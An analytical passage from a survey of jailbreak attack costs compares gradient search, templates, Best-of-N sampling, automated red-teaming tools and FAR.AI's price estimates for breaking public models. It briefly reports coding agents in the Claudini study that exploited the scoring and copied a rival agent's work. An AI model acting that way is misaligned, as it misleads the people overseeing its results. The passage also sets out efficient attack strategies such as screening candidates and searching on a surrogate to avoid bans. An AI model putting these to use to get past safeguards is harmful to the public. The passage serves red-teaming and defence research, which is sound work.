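Gradient search needed about 400 trillion operations to reach 50% risk against Qwen2.5 7B, while PAIR needed 39 trillion and templates needed 23 trillion. Templates also succeeded on more requests within ten steps than gradient search did. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran, 2026) compared four types of attack by the number of operations they used and likewise found that prompt-based methods were more efficient than optimisation.

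The size of the difference is less certain than its direction. The judge that Ehghaghi and colleagues used has 8 billion parameters and read about 2,000 tokens per answer. By their formula, one judgement takes 32 trillion operations, which is more than the reported total for the whole template attack on Qwen2.5 7B, so the published totals don't seem to include a full judgement for every attempt. Excluding the judge, one step of gradient search takes about 50 times as much compute as one template, but adding a full judgement to both reduces the ratio to about six.

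All these attacks were cheap to run. On one graphics processor, gradient search took 54 to 180 seconds per request, and the other two methods took 9 to 18 seconds. If the processor rents for $1 an hour, gradient search costs 1.5 to 5 cents per request, and the other methods cost at most half a cent. The models tested were small and had no separate filters, so the cost ratios between methods are more informative than the dollar amounts.

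### Model size, training and type of harm

From the 0.5B to the 7B version of Qwen2.5, the compute needed to reach 50% risk rose 20-fold for gradient search and 2.8-fold for templates. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that larger models resist gradient search better. But most of the 20-fold increase comes from model size, because a model with 14 times as many parameters needs 14 times as many operations per pass, even if it is no harder to attack. Dividing 20 by 14 leaves about 1.4 times as much searching. Success rates are better evidence of resistance because they don't count the compute per pass. After ten steps, the success rate of gradient search was 99% on the 0.5B model and 73% on the 7B model, while that of templates was 99% and 94%.

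An attacker would use the templates anyway, so the larger model's resistance to gradient search adds little to the price of breaking it.

The Tulu 3 results show that later training can undo earlier resistance. The model learned first from example answers, then from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions. It was hardest to break after the first stage. After the last, templates needed half as much compute to reach 50% risk and broke 90% of requests, up from 50%. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the preference data contained too few attacks and that rewards for correct solutions made careful refusals less of a priority, but they didn't test either explanation. A developer who measures resistance halfway through training and releases the final version could badly misjudge how hard the released model is to attack.

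Extra safety training had mixed effects on Qwen3 4B. It cut PAIR's success rate after ten steps from 98% to 75% and raised the compute PAIR needed by over 40%. Template attacks needed only slightly more compute. Gradient search worked better, succeeding on 67% of requests instead of 36%. The extra training used attacks written in ordinary language, and gradient search produces strings of tokens that look nothing like them. With only one such pair of models, it's hard to know how general this is.

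The averages also hide differences between types of harm. For the safety-trained Qwen3 4B, the compute the template attack needed to reach 50% risk varied about fivefold across categories, with harassment requiring the most and cybercrime the least. In cybercrime and illegal activities, the attack gained more per operation than it did on the ordinary version of the model. Ehghaghi and colleagues think the training data may be responsible, since safety datasets cover some harms more than three times as heavily as others. A criminal who wants help breaking into computers needs only the compute for cybercrime, even if the average across categories is high.

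### Repeated attempts

"Not reached" in the table means only that the attack didn't get to 50% within ten steps. Someone attacking an open-weight model can make thousands of attempts.

Best-of-N sampling is the simplest way to spend a large budget. Software sends random variations of a request until one works. The method needs no attacker model, so almost all of the cost comes from calling the target model and judging its responses. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, tried up to 10,000 variations of each of 159 requests on the leading models of that year. The attack succeeded for 89% of requests on GPT-4o and 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On Claude, the first 100 tries succeeded for 41% of requests, and the next 9,900 added 37 percentage points. A run of 100 tries on GPT-4o cost $9 and had a 50% success rate.

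When Hughes and colleagues resubmitted a successful prompt found this way, it worked only about 20% of the time, so an attacker who wants the same kind of answer again should expect to make about five calls.

Combining attack methods can greatly reduce the number of calls. Combined with an attack that uses very long prompts, best-of-N needed 274 tries instead of 6,000 to reach a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. However, longer prompts use more tokens per call, so the total cost would have fallen by a smaller percentage than the number of tries.

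Hughes and colleagues found that success followed a simple curve, where N is the number of tries and a and b are constants fitted to each model:

−ln(success rate) = a × N^(−b)

Predictions of the final success rates based on only the first 1,000 tries were off by an average of 4.6 percentage points. They tended to be too low for the models that turned out easiest to break.

The slow growth comes from differences between requests. If each try at a request has an independent 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 63% after 100 tries and 99% after 500. If each try has a 0.01% chance, it takes 10,000 tries to reach 63%. A test set contains both kinds of request. Attacks on the easy ones succeed early, so most later tries go to the difficult ones.

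Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turn this into a forecasting method. They assume that the chances of success across requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For large numbers of tries, the share of requests still unbroken is then proportional to N^(−α), where α depends on how many very difficult requests there are. Starting from a test with n tries, the forecast is:

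share unbroken after N tries = share unbroken after n tries × (n ÷ N)^α

If 100 tries leave 40% of requests unbroken and α is 0.4, 1,000 tries would leave 16% and 10,000 would leave 6%. The first tenfold increase in tries would break another 24% of the requests, and the second only 10%. In tests with three attacks and two targets, Feng and colleagues used results from 100 tries to predict success at 1,000, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. The average error was 12.04 points for a simple calculation that treated each request's observed success rate as its true rate.

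Their results also show that the best attack depends on how many tries the attacker can make. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a red-team generator beat random variation on the first try, but random variation had overtaken it by the 15th. After 1,000 tries, random variation had succeeded on 93% of requests and the generator on 75%. Against Llama-3.1-8B, random variation took 484 tries to succeed on 95% of requests, while a different generator took 320. That generator needs about a third fewer calls to the target model, but writing each attack adds cost, so random variation may still be cheaper where calls cost little and nobody is watching for abuse.

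Biroli (2026) disputes the fixed exponent in *Escaping Alignment*. In tests of two small Qwen models with up to 10,000 tries per request, the exponent kept rising, from 0.1 at two tries to more than 2 after several hundred. Making ten times as many tries leaves 79% of the surviving requests unbroken at an exponent of 0.1, but only 1% at an exponent of 2. A forecast with a constant exponent would make the model look safer against large numbers of tries than it is. Biroli's alternative assumes a different spread of difficulty across requests. Fitted to 100 variations of each request, it predicted the surviving share with more tries to within a factor of about 1.2, while the beta method was off by a factor of 1.7 on one model and nearly 2 on the other. Most runs added noise inside the model, which requires access to its weights, but the same pattern held when Biroli varied the text.

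Studies also disagree about how attack success grows at the largest compute budgets. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) reports that inserting adversarial text changes this growth from polynomial to exponential, which is much faster. Biroli argues that a finite test set can produce the appearance of such a change. Once attacks have succeeded on almost every request, the curve reflects only the hardest one left, and the chance that a single request survives always shrinks exponentially as the budget grows. Larger test sets would help distinguish the two explanations. Wang and colleagues instead fit a curve that rises quickly and then saturates. If that is right, more compute will eventually add almost nothing, and an attacker will have to change method.

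All these curves depend on which judge scores the answers. When Biroli had two automated judges score the same answers, one flagged 4.4% as harmful and the other 0.3%, so using the first would make a success look about 15 times cheaper. In a blind human check, 14% of the answers flagged by the first judge were harmful, compared with 79% for the second. Under the stricter labels, up to 43 of 400 requests had still not produced a harmful answer by the end of the attack.

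Repeated sampling makes such errors worse. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of refusals, independently each time, will report a jailbreak on 63% of requests after 100 tries, even if the target refuses every time. Hughes and colleagues avoided this by reading every flagged answer themselves, which adds labour to the cost of the test.

A low success rate per try is weak protection against an attacker who can try many times. In *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a defence stopped 99.8% of single tries on one model, but an attacker with 100 tries at each of 100 harmful requests succeeded on 12 of them.

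### Diminishing returns in an adaptive search

In *ContextualJailbreak*, Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues (2026) tested an adaptive attack in which an attacker model writes simulated conversations. Unlike Best-of-N, the attack uses the scores of earlier attempts to guide later ones. Each valid attempt takes one call to the attacker model and one to the target. A small judge model discards plain refusals, so the larger judge evaluates only the remaining answers.

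The researchers allowed 100 attempts at each of 50 HarmBench requests and scored the answers from 0 to 5. A score of 4 means nearly complete instructions that a competent person could finish, and 5 means a detailed guide that a novice could follow. On Qwen3 8B, ten attempts were enough to get a score of at least 4 on every request. On gpt-oss-120B, a much larger open-weight model from OpenAI, the share of requests that reached that score rose from 40% after ten attempts to 74% after 50 and 90% after 100.

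Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues conclude that most of the gains come early and that large budgets are often inefficient, which is true at the lower bar. But at a score of 5, gpt-oss-120B went from 28% after 10 attempts to 46% after 50 and 72% after 100, so the last 50 attempts added more than the 40 before them.

We can use these figures to estimate how many attempts each additional success took. The first ten attempts at each request produced 14 top-scoring answers from at most 500 attempts, or up to 36 attempts per answer. Attempts 11 to 50 produced nine more, at up to 160 attempts each, and attempts 51 to 100 produced another 13, at up to 104 each. Successes in the last group took about three times as many attempts as those in the first, but the number had stopped rising by the time the budget ran out. An evaluator who stopped at 50 attempts per request would have missed over a third of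 the top-scoring answers.

With only 50 requests, a few lucky results could explain the late rise. The main judge, gpt-oss-120B, was also the hardest target, and Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues leave human checks of the judge's scores to future work.

### Searching on a different model

An attacker who fears a ban can search for an attack using an open-weight model, called a surrogate, and send only the finished attack to the closed target.

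Ehghaghi and colleagues used gradient search to develop attacks on a surrogate model, then transferred them to Qwen3 8B, which stood in for a closed model. The transferred attacks succeeded on 15% of requests and never came near 50%. Success rose over the first few search steps and then levelled off, so more compute on the surrogate didn't help. The amount of compute used is unclear, because the paper identifies the surrogate as an 8B Tulu model in one place and as the 0.5B Qwen2.5 in another. Each step would take about 16 times as many operations on the larger model.

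Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues had more success with conversations. They took the 40 highest-scoring attacks on gpt-oss-120B and sent them unchanged to five closed models. The attacks scored at least 4 on 90% of requests with GPT-4o-mini and 70% with both GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but on only 17.5% with Claude Opus 4.7 and 15% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. All 40 attacks had already worked perfectly on gpt-oss-120B, so these rates exclude requests on which the original search failed.

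Even at a 15% transfer rate, an attacker needs only about seven calls to the target per success, fewer than the 10 to 56 that PAIR averaged on 2023 models, and the target's provider sees none of the search. This comparison applies to an attacker who will accept an answer to any of the 40 requests. Someone who needs one particular answer may find that the attack for it doesn't transfer, and then has to search on the closed model.

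The difference between the two methods may arise because gradient search fits its string of tokens closely to one model's weights, while a misleading conversation exploits tendencies that many models share. However, the low rates on both Claude models suggest that developers can train some of those tendencies away.

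## What automated attack studies report spending

Some researchers publish what an automated attack cost them, and the totals, which run from 47 cents to about $1,000, cover different things. *AUTORISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri of Microsoft, 2026) spent $115.85 on two collections of 200 attack prompts each, which anyone can send unchanged to another model. *AGENTICRED* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) spent roughly $500 to $1,000 on a search that produced programs that look for a new attack on every request. *Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) trained a red-team generator, and *Claudini* (2026) used coding agents to write better search algorithms. *Comparative Analysis of Automated Red Teaming in LLMs* (Martignago, Pagliuso Neto and Miers), presented at the Brazilian cybersecurity symposium SBSeg 2026, compared three older tools on one target.

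The table gives dollar costs where available and amounts of work otherwise. Its success rates can't be used to rank the tools, because the studies used different requests, judges and numbers of tries.

| Study and tool | Fixed cost | Marginal cost | Time | Hardware | Targets and success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gautam and colleagues: AutoRISE, first run | $41.07 | $1–$3 per further model | 3 hours | None (hosted models only) | GPT-4.1: 87% of prompts; GPT-5.2: 3% |
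| Gautam and colleagues: AutoRISE, second run | $74.78 | $1–$3 per further model | 12.5 hours | None (hosted models only) | GPT-4.1: 42% of prompts; GPT-5.2: 8.5% |
| Yuan and colleagues: AgenticRed | About $500–$1,000 | A new search per request | 5 days | Machines to host small targets | Llama-2-7B: 96% of requests; GPT-5.1: 100% |
| Hu and colleagues: Jailbreak-Zero, untrained | Almost none | 1,000 drafts and up to 30 target calls per request | – | Machines to host 8B–27B models | GPT-4o: 99.5% of requests; GPT-5: 14–23% |
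| Hu and colleagues: Jailbreak-Zero, trained | 180,000 tested drafts, plus training | 1.8 drafts per success | – | Machines to train a 27B model | Llama 3.1 8B: 56% of drafts |
| *Claudini* | 100 experiments and a coding agent | 300,000 trillion operations per request | – | Computing cluster | gpt-oss-safeguard-20B: 80% of requests |
| Martignago and colleagues: GPTFuzzer | $0.47 | 500 target calls per request | 3.1 hours | One graphics processor | Llama 3.1 8B: 15 of 18 requests |
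| Martignago and colleagues: PAPILLON | Almost none | $0.15 per request | 5.8 hours | One graphics processor | Llama 3.1 8B: 4 of 18 requests |
| Martignago and colleagues: AttnGCG | None | 21 minutes of computing per request | 6.4 hours | One graphics processor | Llama 3.1 8B: 1 of 18 requests |

### Paying once for a set of prompts

AutoRISE gives a coding agent (Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6) a program that writes attack prompts. The agent edits the program, which then runs for five minutes against the target models. Judges from three companies score every answer, and an attack succeeds if at least two of them rate the answer harmful. The agent keeps the edit if a combined score goes up and otherwise returns to the previous version. Success rate makes up 60% of the score, and the rest rewards variety and coverage.

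The first run attacked four models with moderate defences and found 579 jailbreaks, at 7 cents each. The second attacked GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, two better-defended OpenAI models, and found 258, at 29 cents each. The agent's nine starting techniques worked only 1–2% of the time in the second run, so many cycles found very little until the agent devised two new techniques, which produced 97% of the run's jailbreaks.

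Gautam and colleagues put the cost of trying the finished prompts on another model at $1 to $3. Under the reuse formula, the cost per target is $115.85 divided by the number of targets, plus that $1 to $3:

| Targets tested | Share of the fixed cost | Total per target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $115.85 | $116.85–$118.85 |
| 10 | $11.59 | $12.59–$14.59 |
| 100 | $1.16 | $2.16–$4.16 |

By the hundredth target, the marginal cost is between half and three-quarters of the total, so testing still more models would save little.

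This calculation assumes that the prompts keep working, and on stronger models most of them don't. In the first collection, 87% of the prompts succeeded on GPT-4.1 but only 3% on GPT-5.2. In the second, 17 of 200 prompts (8.5%) succeeded on GPT-5.2. If sending all 200 costs $3, each success costs about 18 cents. That is cheap, but the attacker can't choose which questions get answered. Successes are also hard to repeat. When the researchers retried prompts that had worked on GPT-5.4, only about 29% worked again.

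Judging took 54–72% of the money because three models read every prompt and answer, including the failures. Gautam and colleagues had reason to spend on judging, since their first scoring instructions often counted an answer as harmful for just discussing the topic. Among 1,100 human-labelled examples, 66.5% of the answers flagged under those instructions were harmful, compared with 91.3% under the revised ones. An attacker can be less careful and use one judge, which would have cut the total by 36–48% if the three cost about the same.

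The reported cost may also be incomplete. The two runs had 186 five-minute cycles, which add up to 15.5 hours, about the same as the roughly 15.4 hours reported. The reported time therefore seems to leave out the time the agent spent reading results and editing code. If the cost also leaves out the tokens the agent used for that work, adding an assumed $1 per edit would bring the total to about $300.

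A separate test suggests that the agent is much more successful when it has more freedom to rewrite the program. Over 30 cycles against GPT-4.1, the average success rate in the later cycles was 46% for an agent that could change only numerical settings, 64% for one that could also add techniques, and 79% for one that could rewrite anything.

### Paying for a program that searches

AgenticRed also has a language model write attack code, but it keeps the code rather than the prompts. In each generation, GPT-5 writes several candidate programs. The system tests each on a small sample of requests, and only the best gets a full evaluation and joins an archive that guides the next generation. Every candidate calls an attacker model, a target and a judge, which helps explain why the search takes days.

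AgenticRed's finished program takes any request its owner chooses and searches until the judge reports a success. Someone who wants a particular answer will find this more useful than a fixed collection of prompts, but each answer requires a search. The searching probably also explains much of the gap between AgenticRed's 100% success rate on GPT-5.1 and AutoRISE's 8.5% on GPT-5.2, since AutoRISE's prompts are each tried once, without revision.

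The judge may also account for some of the gap. Yuan and colleagues' judge wrongly flagged a quarter of the answers that most human raters considered harmless. A program that stops at the first reported success will sometimes stop at one of these false positives. On StrongREJECT, a benchmark that grades how specific and convincing an answer is from 0 to 1, the attacks on Llama-2-7B averaged 0.58, which is much less impressive than a 96% success rate.

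### What it costs to train a generator

Jailbreak-Zero comes in two versions, and the cheaper one involves no training. Gemma 3, a 27-billion-parameter model, writes 1,000 draft attacks for each harmful request. The system runs every draft five times on each of two small open-weight models, and a judge scores the answers. Only the 30 best drafts for each request go to the real target. For the 200 requests in HarmBench, this comes to 200,000 drafts and two million test answers, but at most 6,000 calls that the target's provider could notice.

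This worked on 99.5% of requests for GPT-4o and 96% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On GPT-5 it worked on 14% or 23%, depending on the reasoning setting. At a third setting it never worked, because the service rejected most of the prompts with an error before the model answered. Hu and colleagues suspect that a separate filter caused the rejections. Screening attacks on small models saves money only when the attacks that beat those models also beat the target.

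Hu and colleagues also compared their method, Jailbreak-Zero, with PAIR, giving each the same number of attacker-model calls. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Jailbreak-Zero succeeded on 92% of requests and PAIR on 28%. Hu and colleagues conclude that writing many drafts at once works better than gradually improving one. However, the comparison doesn't count the 10,000 test answers per request that Jailbreak-Zero needs and PAIR doesn't.

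For the trained version, the researchers defined harm by 14 written policies instead of a list of requests. They generated 20,000 drafts per policy, tested each draft five times on Llama 3.1 8B, and counted a draft as successful only if all five answers broke the policy. They then used nine of the policies to train Gemma 3 to favor the kind of draft that had succeeded. Across all 14 policies, the average share of successful drafts rose from 21.1% to 56.2%.

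Each success now takes 1.8 drafts instead of 4.7, which saves about three. The nine training policies needed 180,000 drafts, so it takes about 60,000 successes to make up for the data alone, or fewer for someone who can also use the successful drafts from that data. A developer collecting varied attacks for adversarial training might need that many successes, but an attacker who wants one answer will not.

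A generator also needs retraining as its target improves. Hu and colleagues trained the target to refuse the attacks found so far, retrained the generator against the improved target, and repeated the process. After two rounds, the success rate of a generator trained to produce varied attacks had fallen from 48.4% to 39.4%. The attacker kept most of its advantage but needed new data and training each round.

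Dollar figures for training are scarce. Gautam and colleagues say that training-based methods take hundreds to thousands of GPU-hours (hours on one graphics processor) and that AutoRISE costs about a hundredth as much. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, a method would have to take about 5,800 GPU-hours to cost a hundred times as much as AutoRISE, so the claim holds only near the top of their range. They cite two works for that range, and the same sentence lists one of them, AutoDAN-Turbo, as a method that avoids training. Training GPT-Red cost far more than any of these methods.

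### Agents that improve the algorithm

*Claudini* gave coding agents 33 published attack methods, most of them related to GCG, a gradient search, along with their results and a fixed computing budget. The agents then wrote, tested and revised new methods without human help. Like GCG, these methods need the target model's weights.

One target was gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. On 40 harmful requests that the agent had not seen, the best published method got past it 47.5% of the time and the agent's best method 80%. Both used 300,000 trillion operations per request, which would cost about 42 cents on a processor that sustains 400 trillion operations a second at $2 an hour. Dividing by the success rates gives a cost per success of 88 cents for the published method and 52 cents for the agent's, about 40% less.

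Finding the new method took very little computing. The agent developed it on a single request, and each experiment took 1,000 trillion operations. That processor would run 100 such experiments in about four minutes, so nearly all of the fixed cost must have come from the coding agent and the people supervising it.

The agents needed supervision. In one run, Claude ran out of real improvements and began to exploit the scoring, for example by starting each search from the previous best answer. In another, an agent running GPT-5.5 found a competing agent's work on the same machines and copied from it, so the researchers had to rewind the run.

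The agents' methods also worked on other models. A method developed on three unrelated small models succeeded in all 50 prompt-injection tests on Meta-SecAlign-70B, which Meta had trained to resist such attacks. Published methods reached at most 82%, even after an automatic tuner had tried 100 settings for each of 25 of them. An attacker who reuses the method must still run a new search each time, which here took a million trillion operations and cost about $1.40 on the same assumptions.

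The agents depended on existing ideas, which they mostly recombined and tuned. On one task, where lower scores are better, Claude's best score was 0.12 with the full library and 2.12 when it started with only GCG and an internet connection. AutoRISE started with nine known techniques and AgenticRed with two hand-designed systems. The reported costs exclude the years of published research that supplied this material. A new attacker wouldn't pay for that research either, because it is free to read.

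### Reusable templates and per-request search

Martignago and colleagues tested three tools, GPTFuzzer, PAPILLON and AttnGCG, on the same 18 HarmBench requests, with 500 rounds per request. GPTFuzzer starts from templates that people wrote, has a language model vary them, and tries each new template on all 18 requests at once. PAPILLON starts with no templates and writes attacks for one request at a time. AttnGCG is a variant of GCG.

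GPTFuzzer's language-model calls cost 3 cents per request broken, and PAPILLON's cost 68 cents. The difference would grow with more requests, because GPTFuzzer could reuse the same 500 templates. For 200 requests, its calls could still cost 47 cents in total, while PAPILLON's would cost about $30.

These figures leave out the cost of the machine that ran the target model. Adding processor time at $2 an hour would bring the cost per success to about $0.45 for GPTFuzzer, $3.57 for PAPILLON and $12.86 for AttnGCG. PAPILLON would then cost about eight times as much per success as GPTFuzzer, down from 22 times.

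The scoring may have favoured GPTFuzzer. For each request, the researchers rechecked GPTFuzzer's apparent successes until a second judge confirmed one, but they rechecked only PAPILLON's best attempt. They also note that 18 requests are too few for a firm ranking, and that PAPILLON's creators recommend 100 tries per request because later tries add little.

Both template tools used GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model, to write their variations. When the researchers switched PAPILLON to the newer GPT-4o-mini, the model refused much more often to reword harmful requests, so they switched back. Safety training can therefore raise an attacker's costs even when the model is only helping with the attack and isn't its target, though an open-weight model would avoid the problem.

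The result also depends on the target model. *Fair ASR* gave every attack the same 100 target calls per request. GPTFuzzer succeeded on 78.5% of requests for Llama 3.1 8B, close to the 83% reported at SBSeg, but on only 15% for GPT-4o. PAIR, which searches separately for each request, succeeded on 79.5% for Llama and 78.5% for GPT-4o. GPTFuzzer's price on the small Llama model is therefore a poor guide to choosing an attack for GPT-4o.

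The ranking of attacks also changes with the number of calls. With five calls per request to Llama 3.1 8B, TAP (a relative of PAIR that explores several revisions at once) succeeded on 60.5% of requests and random variation on 43.5%. With 100 calls, random variation led by 96% to 91.5%. On GPT-4o, however, TAP still led after 100 calls, by 85% to 54.5%. TAP suits an attacker who fears a ban and can make only a few calls, while random variation suits one with cheap access to a weak model.

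He and colleagues built an attack, ReCode, from parts of earlier attacks that used few resources. Against GPT-5, it succeeded on 85% of requests within 20 calls, using 7.2 attacker-model calls per request. TAP succeeded on 50%, using 45 attacker-model calls per request. Dividing calls by success rate gives 8.5 attacker-model calls per success for ReCode and 90 for TAP. The comparison doesn't estimate monetary cost, since it leaves out token use, prices and the labour of writing templates.

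### Why cheaper AI doesn't settle the trend

The tokens these tools consume are rapidly getting cheaper. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. An earlier Epoch AI estimate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score.

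An attacker benefits fully from this trend only on work that a model of constant ability can do, such as judging. If the judging in AutoRISE became 13 times cheaper and nothing else changed, the total would fall from $115.85 to between $39 and $58, a two- to threefold drop.

Calls to the target are different, because an attacker who wants help from the newest model has to pay its price. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of running benchmarks stayed flat or rose even as the price of a given level of performance fell.

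The newest model is also usually harder to break. In the better of AutoRISE's two collections, 87% of prompts succeeded on GPT-4.1 and 12.2% on GPT-5.4, so each success on the newer model takes seven times as many prompts. If every input became 13 times cheaper over the same period, the cost per success would still fall by a factor of 1.8. If only judging became 13 times cheaper, the cost per success would rise by a factor of 2.4 to 3.6.

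Cheaper AI could also reduce attack costs by more than the fall in token prices, because the same money buys a stronger attacker model. A token price index doesn't measure that effect or the improvement in target models.

### Has anyone shown that attacks are getting cheaper?

To show a trend, a study would have to use the same harmful requests and the same standard of success at several dates, try the best attack available at each date, and count all the spending. Testing the same model throughout would measure progress in attacking, while testing the best-defended model at each date would measure what an attacker actually faces. None of these studies does all of this for either kind of target.

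*Claudini* reruns attack methods published between 2019 and 2026 on the same five models with equal computing. It scores how close each method comes to forcing a model to produce a random string of text, and lower scores are better. The best method from 2019 scored 8.23, GCG in 2023 scored 4.43, and the best from 2024 scored 3.23. No published method from 2025 or 2026 improved on that, but methods developed by AI agents reached 1.85. Attacks on these models have clearly become more efficient, although progress by human researchers seems to have stalled after 2024.

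However, the score doesn't measure the cost of a jailbreak, because the test uses random text instead of harmful answers and the researchers removed the parts of each method designed to defeat safety training. A method can therefore do badly on this test and still be a good jailbreak. The 40% saving on gpt-oss-safeguard-20B is closer to a real cost, but it compares only two points on one model.

Reported attack success against GPT-5 also rose, from at most 23% of requests with Jailbreak-Zero, first released in January 2026, to 85% with ReCode in August. The two studies used different requests, judges and numbers of tries, so the difference doesn't show that attacks became cheaper. The tenfold gap in attacker calls between TAP and ReCode is better evidence of a fall in cost, because He and colleagues ran both under the same conditions. But they designed ReCode after seeing how the older attacks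 performed, and they tested it on only 100 requests.

The cost of attacking an unchanged model will probably fall as methods improve and computing gets cheaper. The cost of attacking the best-defended model of the day may instead be rising. The clearest evidence is a 40-fold increase in the time the UK AI Security Institute spent searching for attacks, but that figure compares only two models and measures experts' time, so it can't establish a general trend.

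## What it costs to break models in public use

Most of the attacks priced so far ran against small or older models, often on the researchers' own machines, without the filters and account bans that protect models in public use. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues estimated what it costs to break four publicly used models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5. British government testers have measured how many hours of expert work such attacks take. Some attacks look very cheap in dollars, but attacks appear to be getting much harder when measured in hours.

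### The FAR.AI search

Timm and colleagues assembled 67 jailbreak techniques. They adapted most from papers, code repositories and online forums, and developed a few themselves. Of the 67, 23 are ways of framing a harmful request, and the other 44 add to it, disguise it or follow it up. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, of which the researchers tested 1,500. Software generated 1,000 of these combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer specified the other 500. All 1,500 were static attacks.

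The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Each domain had 72 requests. Half were technical questions whose answers have little legitimate use, and half were more general questions with obviously harmful intent.

The first stage tested each attack on eight requests per domain, and an attack advanced in a domain if it succeeded on at least four. The second stage used 24 new requests and again required success on half. The last stage used all 72 requests, and an attack that succeeded on at least 75% of them counted as a universal jailbreak. An attack that passed in several domains counted only once in a model's total.

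The eight-request screen rarely rejects a good attack. An attack that works 75% of the time has a 97% chance of passing, and one that works 25% of the time has an 11% chance. The first stage took 240,000 trials, about a ninth of what the full test would have needed.

### Which models broke

On Grok 4.5, 63 of the 1,000 random attacks and 385 of the expert's 500 were universal jailbreaks. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the numbers were 18 and 231. Neither set produced any on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, or on the older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

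The expert didn't tailor the attacks to particular models. The expert's attacks on Grok and Gemini tended to succeed more often in the domains where random attacks did too (a rank correlation of 0.93). Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert exploited the same weak points more effectively. Random search therefore seems to be a decent way to find where a model is weak, although it greatly understates how vulnerable the model is to a skilled attacker.

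No attack was universal in biology on any of the four models. Filters probably explain much of this. When the researchers sent the biological requests with no jailbreak, each provider's system rejected at least 80% of them before the model wrote anything. In the other domains, Gemini's system rejected almost nothing, and Grok's rejected 39% of chemical requests and very few others. Fable 5's system rejected every request in every domain. GPT-5.6 Sol's system let most chemical, nuclear and explosives requests through, but still no jailbreak was universal in those domains, so early rejection isn't the only defence that works.

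Some models gave harmful answers without a jailbreak. When the researchers asked each of the 180 technical questions ten times, Grok 4.5 gave at least one harmful answer to 15 of them. Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol each did so for one question, and Fable 5 for none.

### How FAR.AI calculates a price

The best-known figures from the test are $58 per universal jailbreak for Grok and $278 for Gemini. Each is the money spent on random search divided by the number of jailbreaks the search found. These figures imply total spending of roughly $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini.

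FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), also puts the cost of breaking Grok in the cyber domain at $24. It describes $58 as enough to develop an attack that extracted harmful information from Grok in every domain tested. The technical results don't support the $58 claim, because no attack was universal in biology on Grok 4.5 and most jailbreaks found by random search worked in only one domain.

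An average suits somebody who wants dozens of jailbreaks. Since a criminal may need only one, Timm and colleagues also estimate what an attacker would spend before finding the first. Their imaginary attacker takes candidates from the pool in random order and stops as soon as one proves to be universal. The calculation has four factors:

expected cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried × redundancy

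The price per attempt comes from the number of tokens used and the provider's public prices.

The number of attempts per candidate depends on how the attacker tests. By a standard sample-size calculation, it takes 103 attempts to tell a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75%. A careful attacker tries each candidate eight times, drops it if fewer than four attempts succeed, and spends the other 95 attempts only on candidates that pass. If 10% pass, the average is 8 + 0.10 × 95, or 17.5 attempts per candidate.

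The number of candidates an attacker should expect to try is the pool size divided by the number expected to pass both tests. If one candidate in 50 would pass, that is about 50. Each candidate close to the 75% bar counts as a fraction of a passing candidate, because it might pass or fail by luck.

Redundancy measures how many techniques the successful jailbreaks share, and higher redundancy raises the price. It is 1 if the jailbreaks share no techniques and 10 if there are ten identical jailbreaks.

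Suppose each attempt costs 5 cents, 10% of candidates survive the screen, one in 50 is universal and the redundancy is 2. With an average of 17.5 attempts per candidate, the expected cost is $0.05 × 17.5 × 50 × 2, or $87.50. An attacker who skips the screen and tests every candidate 103 times pays $515.

The redundancy factor is the most debatable part. An attacker who tries jailbreaks at random from a fixed pool, ten of which work, will find the first working one equally soon whether the ten are identical or completely different. The factor therefore makes the price too high for an attacker with FAR.AI's pool. It makes more sense for an attacker with different techniques, who might be missing the one idea that all ten depend on.

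The table shows the estimates for the two models that broke. Biology is missing because no attack was universal there.

| Target and attacker | Chemical | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5, screening first | $102 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Grok 4.5, no screening | $719 | $838 | $925 | $954 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, screening first | $307 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
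| Gemini 3.1 Pro, no screening | $3,300 | $2,800 | $1,900 | $6,200 |

The formula gives prices well above the averages. For Grok in the cyber domain, it gives $206, while the average is $24. The announcement's statement that both models broke for under $300 is true of the averages, but by the formula, breaking Gemini costs more than $300 in every domain.

Screening makes the search about 5 to 11 times cheaper. It saves the most where few candidates survive. The ratios in the table imply that about 15% survived for cyber requests on Grok and 2% for chemical requests on Gemini. Even one trial attempt per candidate gives most of the saving, so an attacker needs very little sophistication to get the low price. Screening with one attempt cuts Grok's median price across the five domains from $925 to $129, and screening with three cuts it to $122.

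### What "over $14,200" means

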